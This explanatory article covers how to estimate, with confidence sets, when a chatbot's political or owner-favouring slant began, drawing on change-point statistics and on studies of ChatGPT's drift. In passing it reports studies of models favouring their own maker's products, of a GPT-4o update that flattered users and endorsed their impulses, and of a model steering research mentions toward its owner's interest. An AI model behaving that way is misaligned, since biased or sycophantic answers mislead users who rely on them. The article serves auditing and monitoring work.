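# Estimating when a chatbot's political or owner-favouring slant began

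## What it means to date the start of a slant

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok answers questions using a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text which words tend to follow which. The company behind the chatbot runs it on its own machines and can change it at any time. Many people now ask these systems political questions. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which 46 percent of Americans used AI to get the news at least occasionally. A chatbot has a *slant* when its answers systematically favour one political side, or the chatbot's owner, over comparable alternatives. Dating a slant means using whatever answers people happened to save to estimate when it began, and stating how far off that estimate could be.

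Suppose that on 1 October a user asks a chatbot which of four AI assistants a small office should buy, and it recommends its own maker's product without giving a reason. A colleague has kept an answer to the same question from 1 August, which compared the four and recommended none. These two answers are very weak evidence that the chatbot changed at all, so saying that it changed in August or September assumes too much.

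### One answer is one draw

A language model composes its answer piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from a distribution over the candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeatedly sent identical prompts to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every answer was worded differently. At a temperature of zero, which should in principle remove the randomness, there was still about one distinct answer for every four runs.

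A chatbot can word two answers differently and still express the same opinion. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 actions of US presidents from −5 to +5, giving each the same prompt twice in a row every day for 30 days. The two scores for an action differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. They had opposite signs in under 1% of pairs for the Claude models and in almost 4% for Gemini. So on these items, a single answer was a fairly good guide to the next one.

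On other questions, a single answer is a poor guide. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts in which a user weighs a job offer and asks for relevant research. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 mentioned one particular paper, which tends to make a dull job look more bearable, in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Betley and colleagues note that such a bias cannot be measured from a single sampled answer, and they found it by comparing whole distributions of answers.

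Those two figures can stand in for the rates before and after an imagined change. If a chatbot gave slanted answers 15% of the time in August and 50% of the time in October, the chance of getting a clean answer in August and a slanted one in October would be 0.85 × 0.5, or about 43%. If the rate had been 50% all along, the chance of the same pair would be 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. The pair therefore favours a change by a factor of only 1.7, which is very weak evidence, and it is weaker still if the colleague searched a folder of old answers for one that contrasted with the new one.

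### The terms

The quantity of interest is therefore the *slant rate*, the probability that a *grader* (the person or model who scores the answers) marks an answer to a given set of prompts as slanted in a stated direction. The direction must be stated because a chatbot can lean towards its owner on one subject and away from it on another. Slant also has to be separated from differences in quality, since a company's product may really be the best of those compared. To account for this, Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, compared models' rankings of AI companies' products with the products' benchmark results, and found that models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than the benchmarks would justify.

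A *prompt panel* is a fixed list of questions that somebody puts to a chatbot in identical form on every *sampling date*, which is any day when they run the panel and save the answers. Identical form includes the order of the items. Vasilyev shuffled the order of the 40 actions from one day to the next, and scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day, most likely because of the shuffling. The *sampling gap* is the time between two successive sampling dates.

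In statistics, a *change-point* is the position in an ordered series of observations where the distribution producing them changes, such as between the 40th saved answer and the 41st. The *onset* is the calendar time when the slant rate changed. If the 40th answer dates from 1 August and the 41st from 1 October, knowing the exact change-point still leaves a 61-day range for the onset.

A sensible statement about an onset thus names a range of dates. A *confidence set* is the collection of candidate onsets that the data do not rule out, built so as to contain the true one with a stated frequency, such as 95%. Hore and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal changepoint localization*, write the requirement for a change-point $\xi$ and a set $C$ as

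$$\mathbb{P}(\xi \in C) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

with $\alpha = 0.05$ for a 95% set. They ask that it hold wherever the change lies and whatever the distributions before and after it. The 95% describes the procedure: over many uses, it produces a set that contains the true change-point at least 95 times in 100. Nothing in the definition promises a small set. With poor data a valid procedure may return nearly every candidate date, and that is then the correct result.

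### What can change behind one name

A chatbot has several parts, and changing any of them can alter its slant rate even when its name stays the same.

A chatbot's answers depend partly on its weights, the numbers set by training, which the maker can replace after training the model further. They also depend on the *system prompt*, standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation and can rewrite without retraining. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, to attach either its own name or a rival's to a list of good and bad words. In the public web interface, it matched its own name with the good words and the rival's with the bad ones in 90% of items against Claude and 98% against Gemini. Through the API, the channel by which programs reach a model, the figures were 51% and 53%, where 50%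 is chance. When the experimenters added one line to the system prompt telling the model that it was ChatGPT, the figures rose to 91% and 94%. Pairing words is very different from advising a customer, but the result means that an owner-favouring tendency can appear in full from one day to the next without any change to the weights.

Filters check what goes into the model and what comes out. Anthropic runs automated checks on every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and many of the requests they block go to another model instead. Under a related arrangement for Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic shows the user a notice, labels the answer with the name of the model that gave it, and keeps the conversation on the less capable model until the user switches back. A grader who overlooked the label would score two models as one. This mistake is apparently easy to make, since according to *Claude’s Benchmark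 Problems*, a news article on independent tests of Fable 5, even professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting.

Routing, the choice of which model handles a request, also happens without any filter. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that picks between a fast model and a slower reasoning model according to the type of conversation, its complexity and the user's wording. OpenAI trained this router continuously on users' behaviour, so the mix of models answering a fixed question could drift by itself. Smaller versions took over once a user had reached a usage limit, so they could end up answering part of a long panel of questions sent from one account.

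If a chatbot searches the web before it answers, a slant can begin because the pages it finds have changed, even if the owner has done nothing. Metaxa and Engler also point to memory features, which store facts about a user and carry them into later chats, so two people may get different answers on the same day. The infrastructure that serves the model can also fail. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. InfoQ (2025) reported that the trouble had at first looked like normal variation.

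A model's release date is a poor guide to when a behaviour began, because the model can change while keeping its name. GPT-4o arrived in ChatGPT in May 2024. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company then made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness within a year. The last of these made the model noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI began rolling it out, without advance notice, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday night to soften the effect, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A user who saved one answer each day that week could have recorded three different versions of the model under the same name.

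The onset can also differ between users. During Vasilyev's 30 days, Mistral, a French AI company, was moving its customers to a new version of its chatbot in phases that began on 14 September 2026. Vasilyev's account moved on 27 September. From that day, the chatbot's confidence in its scores for the presidential actions fell by about a point on a five-point scale, and the scores became milder. The interface showed little more than a renamed option. Anyone relying on Mistral's release notes would have dated the change in those answers 13 days too early.

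### Whether, when, and through whom

People who ask about a chatbot's new slant tend to combine three questions: whether its behaviour changed, when it changed, and who or what changed it. Evidence that answers one may not answer the others.

*Detection* means determining whether a change occurred, by testing the hypothesis that a single distribution produced all the answers. The usual measures of political bias are of limited help here because they mostly serve to compare one model with another; *Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on auditing chatbots for ideological bias, points out that they were not designed to follow one model through time or catch sudden shifts. *Localization* means determining when the change occurred. Hore and Ramdas run a separate test at each candidate position to check whether the data are compatible with a change exactly there, and they keep the positions that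 pass. Their guarantee assumes that a change occurred, so anyone relying on it must first detect a change or be willing to assume one.

Answering the last question, who or what was responsible, usually requires other kinds of evidence, such as release notes, published system prompts or an admission by the company. Vasilyev's month includes a clear case in which the first two questions have answers but the last does not. On five days between 15 and 21 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral. It scored 8% or 14% of the presidential actions as zero, depending on the setting, compared with 0.2% to 2.5% on other days. The episode ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 had not changed since July, the model gave the same account of itself as before, and Vasilyev does not know the cause.

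Dating a slant means estimating when it began, which can help identify the cause. In Hore and Ramdas's manufacturing example, an engineer wants to know when a machine's output began to shift only to find out what went wrong. The date is less useful for this when the range of possible dates is wide. At five major updates a year, a two-month gap between samples will usually contain an update, so finding one there is little evidence that it caused the slant.

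### Two sources of uncertainty

Random variation in the answers is one reason why an onset is uncertain. Say the colleague had run a panel on 1 August and saved 20 answers, none of them slanted. If the true slant rate was $p$, and the answers were independent draws, the chance of 20 clean answers was $(1-p)^{20}$. This chance falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14.$$

If 0 of 20 answers are slanted, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. For the same problem in medicine, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the shortcut of using 3/n as the upper limit when a surgeon has seen no complications in n operations. They state the rule for n above 30, but at 20 it gives 15%, close to the exact figure. By this rule, it takes about 60 answers, all unslanted, to lower the limit to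 5%, and about 300 to lower it to 1%.

A clean sample from August may be too small to show that the slant began later. If the slant rate today is 12%, a chatbot that behaved the same way in August would still have produced 20 clean answers about 8% of the time. If the rate today is 50%, 20 answers are ample, because the chance that all of them would be clean is about one in a million.

Noise can also hide which gap between test runs contains the onset. For example, a chatbot might have a slant rate of 5% in June and 30% in October, and give 3 slanted answers out of 20 when the panel is run in August. The probability of exactly 3 is 6.0% at the lower rate and 7.2% at the higher rate, so the August run barely helps to decide whether the change came before or after it. Likelihood methods build on comparisons of this sort. With 200 answers in August, the share of slanted answers would almost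 certainly have been close to one rate or the other.

Collecting more answers from the same dates does not narrow the sampling gap. If the colleague has 2,000 answers from 1 August and 2,000 from 1 October, both rates are known to within about two percentage points, but the slant could still have started on any day in between. The saved answers support the midpoint, 31 August, no better than they support 2 August or 30 September. Only an answer from inside the gap, or outside knowledge about the chatbot, can narrow the range.

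Sampling at intervals can also miss a whole episode. The five unusual days of Opus 5 were 15, 16, 18, 19 and 21 September. Anyone running a panel every Sunday would have sampled on the 13th, 20th and 27th and seen only the ordinary Opus 5. If the slant rate differs between two sampling dates, it changed at least once in between, but it may have gone up, down and up again. The word "onset" best fits a single lasting step, as with Mistral, because a slow drift over months does not begin on any one day.

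Metaxa and Engler stress that researchers cannot find out what a chatbot would have answered last week to a question that nobody asked it then. Those who tried to reconstruct Grok's earlier answers in 2025 faced the same difficulty.

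## Classical methods for finding when a rate changed, 1954 to the 1990s

The methods for dating a change in a rate come from quality control, where products are measured as they leave the line to find out when a machine went out of adjustment. According to the survey *Beyond boundaries* (2024), the field began to develop around this need in the 1920s and 1930s. The same mathematics applies to chatbot answers that a grader has marked as slanted or not.

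Suppose that somebody saved ten answers from a chatbot on each of eight sampling dates, at irregular intervals over four months, with these results:

| Day | 0 | 9 | 31 | 38 | 66 | 71 | 90 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted answers out of 10 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Six of the first 40 answers are slanted, compared with 20 of the last 40, so the slant rate probably went up. The date of the increase is harder to determine. The four slanted answers on day 66 could be a high count under the old rate or a slightly low count under the new one.

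### Page's cumulative sum

In 1954 E. S. Page published a method in the journal *Biometrika* that statisticians now call the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The inspector chooses two distributions in advance, $f_0$ for a machine in good order and $f_1$ for a faulty one, and keeps a running score that starts at $W_0 = 0$. After each new observation $x_n$, the score becomes

$$W_n=\max\left(0,\; W_{n-1}+\log\frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}\right).$$

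An observation raises the score if it is more probable under the fault than under normal operation, and lowers it otherwise. The score cannot fall below zero, so a long good spell does not delay detection of a later fault. The inspector raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but later real ones. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) points out that each update takes the same small amount of work however long the record is, because it needs only the previous score and the new observation.

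For the chatbot, suppose the usual slant rate is 15% and the monitor is set to detect a rise to 50%. Each slanted answer adds log(0.50/0.15), or 1.20, to the score, and each clean one subtracts 0.53. The score is still zero after day 38. It reaches 1.6 on day 66, 5.0 on day 71 and 10.1 on day 90. With a threshold of 4, the alarm sounds on day 71. If the slant began between day 38 and day 66, the detection delay was between 5 and 33 days.

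*The state of cumulative sum sequential changepoint testing 70 years after Page* (Aue and Kirch, 2024) describes the purpose of control charts as raising an alarm as soon as the observations no longer look like ordinary fluctuation. Page built his method for this purpose and did not design it to give an interval for the date of the change. Hinkley remarked in his doctoral thesis, *Problems Associated with Points of Discontinuity* (Imperial College London, 1969), that work in this area, especially Page's papers of 1954, 1955 and 1957, had concentrated on testing whether the mean had changed at all.

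The CUSUM's single best guess at the date is the last time the score stood at zero before it climbed. In the example this is day 38, which puts the onset between day 38 and day 66. But the guess depends on the size of the fault chosen in advance. If the target had been a rise from 15% to only 25%, two slanted answers out of ten would have counted as slight evidence of the fault. The score would have left zero on day 38 rather than day 66, and the estimated onset would have moved back to the week between day 31 and day 38. The alarm would also have come later, on day 90. Hinkley showed that, in general, the further the assumed step is from the real one, the more biased and variable the CUSUM's estimate of the date becomes.

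Putting a range around the date of a change after an alarm is a separate problem, and statisticians are still working on it, for example in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (2025). Someone with a folder of old chatbot answers has an easier task, because the whole record is available at once and there is no alarm to raise.

### A likelihood for every gap

In 1970 D. V. Hinkley and E. A. Hinkley treated the case of yes-or-no observations, again in *Biometrika*. Their binomial model fits graded answers directly. Every answer up to the change-point is slanted with probability $p_0$ and every later one with probability $p_1$, all answers are independent, and the rate changes once. (Later methods allow several changes.)

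With eight sampling dates there are seven gaps in which the change could lie. Suppose it came after the $k$-th date. Let $n_1$ be the number of answers up to then and $s_1$ the number of those that were slanted, and let $n_2$ and $s_2$ be the same counts for the later dates. Nobody knows $p_0$ and $p_1$, so the usual course is to put in the values that fit best, which are simply the observed proportions $s_1/n_1$ and $s_2/n_2$. The log-likelihood of a change after date $k$ is then

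$$\ell(k)=\sum_{i=1}^{2}\left[s_i\log\frac{s_i}{n_i}+(n_i-s_i)\log\frac{n_i-s_i}{n_i}\right].$$

Statisticians call this a profile likelihood, because it keeps only the best-fitting rates for each candidate. For a change after the fourth date, the counts are 6 of 40 and 20 of 40, and the log-likelihood is 6 log 0.15 + 34 log 0.85 + 40 log 0.5, or −44.63. The same calculation for the other gaps gives:

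| Change between days | Slanted before | Slanted after | Log-likelihood | Twice the shortfall from the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 9 | 1 of 10 | 25 of 70 | −48.87 | 8.5 |
| 9 and 31 | 3 of 20 | 23 of 60 | −48.39 | 7.5 |
| 31 and 38 | 4 of 30 | 22 of 50 | −46.08 | 2.9 |
| 38 and 66 | 6 of 40 | 20 of 40 | −44.63 | 0 |
| 66 and 71 | 10 of 50 | 16 of 30 | −45.75 | 2.2 |
| 71 and 90 | 15 of 60 | 11 of 20 | −47.50 | 5.7 |
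| 90 and 120 | 21 of 70 | 5 of 10 | −49.69 | 10.1 |
| No change | 26 of 80 | | −50.45 | 11.6 |

The best estimate is that the change happened between days 38 and 66, but the lead over the neighbouring gaps is small. A change in that gap makes the saved answers about three times as probable as a change between days 66 and 71 would, and about 18 times as probable as a change between days 71 and 90 would.

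The estimated size of the slant varies with the estimated date. A change between days 31 and 38 would mean a rise from 13% to 44%, while a change between days 66 and 71 would mean a rise from 20% to 53%. Whichever split is chosen, the measured rise tends to be too large, as Hinkley noted, because the method picks the split that makes the periods before and after it look most different.

### Which gaps to rule out

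A common rule of thumb is to keep every candidate for which twice the shortfall is below 3.84. This would leave three gaps, placing the onset between day 31 and day 71. The 3.84 threshold comes from the theory of ordinary parameters, such as a single fixed rate. With enough data, the log-likelihood for such a parameter is close to a parabola near its peak, and twice the shortfall at the true value exceeds 3.84 in 5% of samples.

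A change-point moves in jumps from one position to the next, and its log-likelihood is jagged, with no parabola at its peak, however much data there is. Siegmund (1987), in *Confidence Sets in Change-Point Problems*, a report that appeared as a journal article the following year, called this the distinguishing feature of the subject. The usual reasons for expecting different statistical methods to agree in large samples therefore do not apply.

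Hinkley's tables can be used to work out how wrong 3.84 can be for normally distributed measurements whose mean takes one step of known size. If the step is one standard deviation of a single measurement, the cut-off for 95% coverage is 6.2, and a set built with 3.84 would contain the true change-point only about 84% of the time. For a step of two standard deviations, the right cut-off is 5.1, and 3.84 gives about 91% coverage. For three, it is 3.2, so 3.84 is higher than it needs to be. If each date's ten answers count as one measurement, the rise from 15% to 50% is a step of roughly two and a half standard deviations, for which the cut-off would be about 4.2. The rule of thumb is close in this example only because the step happens to be about that size.

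The rule does worse as a test of whether anything changed at all, because it picks the best of seven possible splits, and any of them could look good by chance. The ordinary theory doesn't allow for this, and implies that a value of 11.6 for "no change" would arise by chance about 0.07% of the time. *The power of likelihood ratio and cumulative sum tests for a change* (Worsley, 1983) gives a simple step-by-step procedure for finding the exact distribution of such a maximum in binomial data. Of all the ways to distribute 26 slanted answers among the 80 answers from the eight dates, about 0.45% produce a best split at least as good as the observed one. That is still good evidence of a change, but the probability is about seven times what the ordinary theory gives.

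The correction matters more in longer records. Horvath (1989), in *The limit distributions of likelihood ratio and cumulative sum tests*, proved that, without rescaling, the likelihood ratio statistic has no fixed limiting distribution. It drifts upwards as the record grows, so a fixed cut-off would eventually signal a change in a chatbot that had never changed. The first and last few observations determine the limit, which makes sense because a split near either end compares a few answers with all the others, and a few answers can easily be unusual.

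The same sensitivity can also help. Worsley found that the likelihood ratio test was slightly worse than a cumulative sum test at detecting changes near the middle of a sequence but much better near the ends. It is therefore the better choice for someone who suspects that a chatbot's slant began only a week or two ago.

In 1980 Pettitt proposed a simpler cumulative-sum statistic for yes-or-no data. It compares the running total of slanted answers with the total expected at a steady rate. In the example, a steady rate would give 13 slanted answers by day 38, but the actual total is 6. This is the widest discrepancy in the record, so the method picks the same gap. In Pettitt's simulations of small samples, the simple estimate of the change-point was generally better than the maximum likelihood estimate. However, Siegmund objected to building a confidence set from Pettitt's test because the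 set would be biased towards the middle of the record. This is a drawback for chatbot data because the middle of the record depends on when people began and stopped saving answers, not on when the slant began.

#### Replacing the cut-off

Simulation can replace the 3.84 cutoff. For each candidate gap, the analyst assumes that the change happened there, generates thousands of artificial records using the estimated rates before and after it, and calculates how far that gap falls short of the best one in each record. The candidate is dropped if its shortfall in the real record is larger than 95% of the simulated shortfalls. Dumbgen (1991), in *The Asymptotic Behavior of Some Nonparametric Change-Point Estimators*, developed confidence regions of this kind with the bootstrap, which generates artificial records from the data themselves, and showed that they have the right coverage in large samples.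 A difficulty in small samples is that the simulation treats estimated rates as if they were the true ones.

Siegmund described a conditional test that doesn't require estimating the rates. Suppose again that the change fell in the candidate gap. Then all the answers before it had the same chance of being slanted. Given that, say, 15 of those 60 were slanted, every way of distributing the 15 among the 60 was equally probable, whatever the rate was. The same holds for the answers after the gap. One can therefore keep the two totals fixed, go through the possible arrangements on each side, and count how often the best split of the rearranged record fits at least as well as the best split of the real one. Hore and Ramdas shuffle data on each side of a candidate in the same way in their permutation-based sets, but without the binomial model.

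For the eight dates, the conditional calculation gives 11% for the gap between days 31 and 38 and 19% for the gap between days 66 and 71, so both stay in the 95% set along with the best gap. The gap between days 71 and 90 gets 3%, and the other three are below 2%. The 95% set therefore runs from day 31 to day 71. The rule of thumb gave the same range, but the conditional calculation provides a reason to trust the 95% figure. A 99% set would be much wider, running at least from day 9 to day 90.

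This guarantee depends on the statistical model, whose weakest assumption for chatbots is that answers are independent. Ten answers collected on one afternoon may be affected by shared influences, such as the order of the questions or the version of the chatbot that handled the requests, that differ on another day. Vasilyev's scores, for instance, differed more between consecutive days than within a day. If such influences doubled the variance of each date's count, a standard rough correction would halve all the shortfalls. The shortfalls for the gaps from day 9 to day 31 and from day 71 to day 90 would then both fall below 3.84, widening the range for the onset from 40 days to 81.

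Siegmund also compared several ways to construct a confidence set for the date of a change when the distributions before and after it are known. The crudest takes the best estimate plus or minus a fixed margin. At high confidence levels, this interval must be about twice as long as sets built by ranking candidate dates by likelihood, because it ignores how sharp or flat the likelihood is in the observed data. The likelihood-based sets can split into separate pieces when the likelihood has two peaks. Filling the gaps to make a single interval added almost nothing to the average length, so one can report an unbroken range of dates.

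### Uneven gaps and the Bayesian version

The calculations so far don't depend on how far apart the eight sampling dates were, so the table would be the same if they had been a day apart. The saved answers are equally probable whichever day within a gap the slant began, so the likelihood of a start date is constant within each gap and changes only at the sampling dates.

A Bayesian analysis can provide more information than this, but it requires more assumptions. Smith (1975), in *A Bayesian approach to inference about a change-point in a sequence*, used the posterior probability of each possible change-point and gave detailed analyses for binomial and normal data. To calculate these probabilities, one multiplies each candidate's prior weight by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A year later, Smith published a short note acknowledging that L. D. Broemeling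 had taken a similar approach in 1974.

Smith's candidates are positions in a sequence, and the obvious choice is to give them all the same weight. With samples at irregular times, it is just as natural to give the same weight to every day, so that a gap of 28 days starts with four times the weight of a gap of 7. Applied to the profile likelihood, the two choices give approximately:

| Change between days | Length of gap | Equal weight on each gap | Equal weight on each day |
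|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 9 | 9 days | 1% | under 1% |
| 9 and 31 | 22 days | 1% | 2% |
| 31 and 38 | 7 days | 14% | 5% |
| 38 and 66 | 28 days | 60% | 84% |
| 66 and 71 | 5 days | 20% | 5% |
| 71 and 90 | 19 days | 3% | 3% |
| 90 and 120 | 30 days | under 1% | 1% |

A full Bayesian analysis would average over all possible values of the two rates instead of using only the best-fitting ones. With flat priors on both rates, the best gap gets 57% and 82% instead of 60% and 84%. So the shortcut changes the percentages only slightly, and nearly all of the difference between the two columns comes from the weights.

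Both columns use the same chatbot answers but make different assumptions about when chatbots change. Giving each day equal weight assumes that the maker was as likely to alter the chatbot on one day as on any other. Giving each gap equal weight assumes that a change was more likely, per day, in weeks when somebody happened to be sampling often. This second assumption is hard to defend in general, but it would be more reasonable if the person had run the panel on day 71, only five days after the previous run, because of a rumour that the chatbot had just been updated.

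Someone who knows the maker's release dates might use those instead. Suppose the company announced updates only on day 35 and day 68, and assume that only an announced update could have started the slant. The gap with the highest likelihood is then impossible, and the probability is 42% for day 35 and 58% for day 68. That assumption is strong, however, and after the unexplained episode with Claude Opus 5 in September 2026, a sensible analyst would keep some probability on days without an announcement.

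More answers on each date would only partly reduce this dependence. With a thousand answers per date, the likelihood would identify the gap containing the change under almost any weights, but the probability of any particular day within that gap would still come entirely from the prior.

Siegmund explains that a 95% Bayesian set and a 95% confidence set coincide in an idealised case, with both distributions known, an endless record and equal weight on every position. They no longer match exactly once the rates are unknown. In the example, with equal weight on each gap, the three most probable gaps add up to 94%, so a 95% Bayesian set needs a fourth and runs from day 31 to day 90, compared with day 71 for the conditional test. This fits what Siegmund saw in simulated data, where the Bayesian set was usually larger when both sets were small and smaller when both were large. He did not think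 the evidence favoured either and suggested using whichever was easier to adapt to the problem.

### Why a longer record does not sharpen the date

Collecting four times as many answers from an unchanging chatbot halves the error in its estimated slant rate. The error in an estimated change-point, counted in observations, does not shrink in this way. Hinkley derived the distribution of this error for a very long record in *Inference about the change-point in a sequence of random variables* (1970).

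If both rates are known, the log-likelihoods of the true change-point and a later candidate differ by a sum of terms, one for each answer between them. The candidate wrongly assigns these answers to the old rate, which lowers its log-likelihood on average, though any single answer may raise it. As the candidate moves further from the truth, its log-likelihood relative to the truth therefore follows a random walk that tends downwards. A second walk of the same kind runs backwards from the change through the earlier answers. The estimate is wrong only if one of the walks rises above its starting point, and when this happens it is nearly always close to the start. A longer record adds steps to the far ends of both walks, where they are already too low to affect the estimate.

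The larger the step, the more steeply the walks fall. In Hinkley's tables for normal measurements, the best estimate of the change-point is exactly right 28% of the time when the step is one standard deviation, 64% when it is two and 86% when it is three. With a one-standard-deviation step, the estimate is within ten observations of the true change-point about 94% of the time. These figures hold for any long record, and they also hold when the rates are unknown if there is plenty of data on both sides of the change.

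The eight dates illustrate the limit. Thousands more answers from before day 0 and after day 120 could fix the two rates at exactly 15% and 50%. But the comparison between the best gap and the next one, from day 66 to day 71, would still depend only on the ten answers from day 66, four of which were slanted. Knowing the rates would raise the odds in favour of the best gap over the next one from about 3 to 1 to only about 5 to 1. With equal weight on each gap, the probability of the best one would rise from 60% to 73%.

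Siegmund's results provide a way to estimate the width of the set in advance. If $\delta$ is the size of the step in standard deviations of one observation, the expected number of positions in a set with confidence $1-\alpha$ is, for small $\alpha$, roughly

$$\frac{4\log(1/\alpha)}{\delta^2}.$$

For a 95% set this is about $12/\delta^2$. His more careful approximation gives 12 positions for a step of one standard deviation and 25 for a step of 0.7. The formula does not depend on the length of the record. Yao (1987), in *Approximating the Distribution of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate of the Change-Point*, found that as the step becomes small, the error, suitably rescaled, approaches a single simple distribution, so the pattern is not limited to normally distributed measurements.

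Because the formula squares the size of the step, small slants are much harder to date than large ones. For single answers, a rise from 15% to 50% is a step of about 0.75 standard deviations, which gives a set of about 21 answers, or about two sampling dates at ten answers per date. A rise from 15% to 25% is a step of 0.25 standard deviations, which gives a set of about 190 answers. At ten answers per date, that would be 19 dates, more than twice as many as the example contains. Collecting a hundred answers per date would reduce the set to about two dates, so how to divide a fixed budget between more dates and more answers per date depends on how small a change one hopes to date.

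## Before-and-after comparisons of ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026

The classical methods work on a series of samples, but the first prominent study of change in ChatGPT had only two. By the summer of 2023, many regular users were convinced that OpenAI's GPT-4 had become worse since its release in March. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 using *dated snapshots*, which are model versions that the provider keeps available under an identifier with a date. OpenAI's API offered March and June snapshots of each model.

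Chen and colleagues sent identical prompts to all four snapshots, with the default system prompt and a temperature of 0.1 to keep randomness low. The main results were:

| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Writes code that runs as delivered | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
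| Same code, after removing any extra text | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |
| Answers a sensitive question directly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Answers an opinion-survey question | 97.6% | 22.1% | nearly all | nearly all |

The last row is the most relevant to slant. The 1,506 questions came from public opinion polls, and the prompt was to pick the single best option. One question was whether the United States would become more or less important in the world. GPT-4 chose "less important" in March, but in June it replied that the question was subjective and that it had no personal opinions.

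GPT-3.5 kept answering, but 27% of its opinions had changed by June. To measure chance variation, Chen and colleagues ran each version twice. The March version gave different answers the second time on 2.8% of the questions, and the June version on 7.0%. So roughly a fifth or more of GPT-3.5's answers changed for some reason other than chance. Chen and colleagues did not score whether the new answers were further left or right, so the study is evidence of a change in opinions but not of its direction.

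They also found that 27.9% of GPT-3.5's answers on a US medical licensing exam changed between March and June, but its accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points because new mistakes largely offset the corrections. A slant rate can likewise stay level while many of the underlying answers change.

### When the default answer changes

In *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected to the prime-number test. The version of the paper that went viral that July had used 500 numbers, all prime, so a program that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. When they ran the models on 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. They argued that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that only the default guess had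 changed.

The table's figures come from the later version of the paper, which uses 500 primes and 500 composites and cites Narayanan and Kapoor for similar findings. The June version of GPT-4 called 98.7% of these numbers composite (the paper prints 99.7%, apparently an addition error). It was right about 2.4% of the primes and 99.8% of the composites, so testing only one kind of number would have made it look either hopeless or nearly perfect.

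The balanced set does not support the whole objection, however. To reach 84.0% overall, the March version must have recognised at least 68% of the composites, so it was not simply answering "prime" every time. The results probably differ because Chen and colleagues' composites were easier. They were drawn at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with a factor below 30 to prevent shortcuts. The March version usually wrote out its working and could spot an even number. The June version did not follow the instruction to think step by step, and the average reply fell from 638 characters in March to 4 in June.

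Narayanan and Kapoor also criticised how the code was scored. The June version of GPT-4 had begun to put formatting marks around its programs, and the marks alone stopped them from running. With the extra text removed, GPT-4's score in the revised paper rose from 52% to 70%. This was a rise from 26 to 35 on a test of only 50 problems, but whether GPT-4 appeared to improve or decline depended on the scoring rule. In another test, Chen and colleagues asked for a yes or no in square brackets. GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March but only 0.5% in June, because it had started to capitalise the first letter of the answer.

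The same problems can affect a political panel. Suppose that a panel consists entirely of left-wing statements, and that a chatbot agrees with 70% of them in March and 50% in June. It may have moved to the right, or it may just agree less often with whatever a user puts to it. To separate the two, the panel needs a matching right-wing statement for each left-wing one. If the chatbot agrees with a share $a$ of the left-wing statements and a share $b$ of the right-wing ones, then

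$$\text{habit of agreeing}=\frac{a+b}{2},\qquad \text{political lean}=\frac{a-b}{2}.$$

If $b$ fell from 30% to 10% over the same months, the lean is still 20 points and only the habit has changed. If $b$ rose from 30% to 50%, the habit is the same and the lean has disappeared. The one-sided panel records only $a$, the sum of the habit and the lean, so repeating it cannot separate them.

Refusals cause a similar confusion. Suppose that 40% of the opinions GPT-4 gave were left-leaning in both March and June, and that a grader marks every refusal as unslanted. At the response rates Chen and colleagues found, the slant rate would fall from 39% to 9% without any change in the opinions. Leaving out the refusals would avoid this, but the June figure would then be based on about 330 questions instead of 1,470, and those might well be the least political. It is safer to report the refusal rate separately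 and compare opinions only on questions the chatbot answered both times.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument rests largely on a distinction between capability and behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities in a long, expensive first stage of training. Later fine-tuning, which is cheap and which companies repeat regularly, determines which capabilities it displays. They concluded that the paper had found no loss of capability. That is reassuring about a model's arithmetic, but it does not rule out a change in slant, which is by definition behaviour. If fine-tuning can reverse a model's default answer about prime numbers as a side effect, it could presumably do the same to a default answer about taxes. OpenAI acknowledged on 20 July 2023 that a new version might do worse on some tasks even though most measures had improved, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over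 Time*.

### The same design applied to politics

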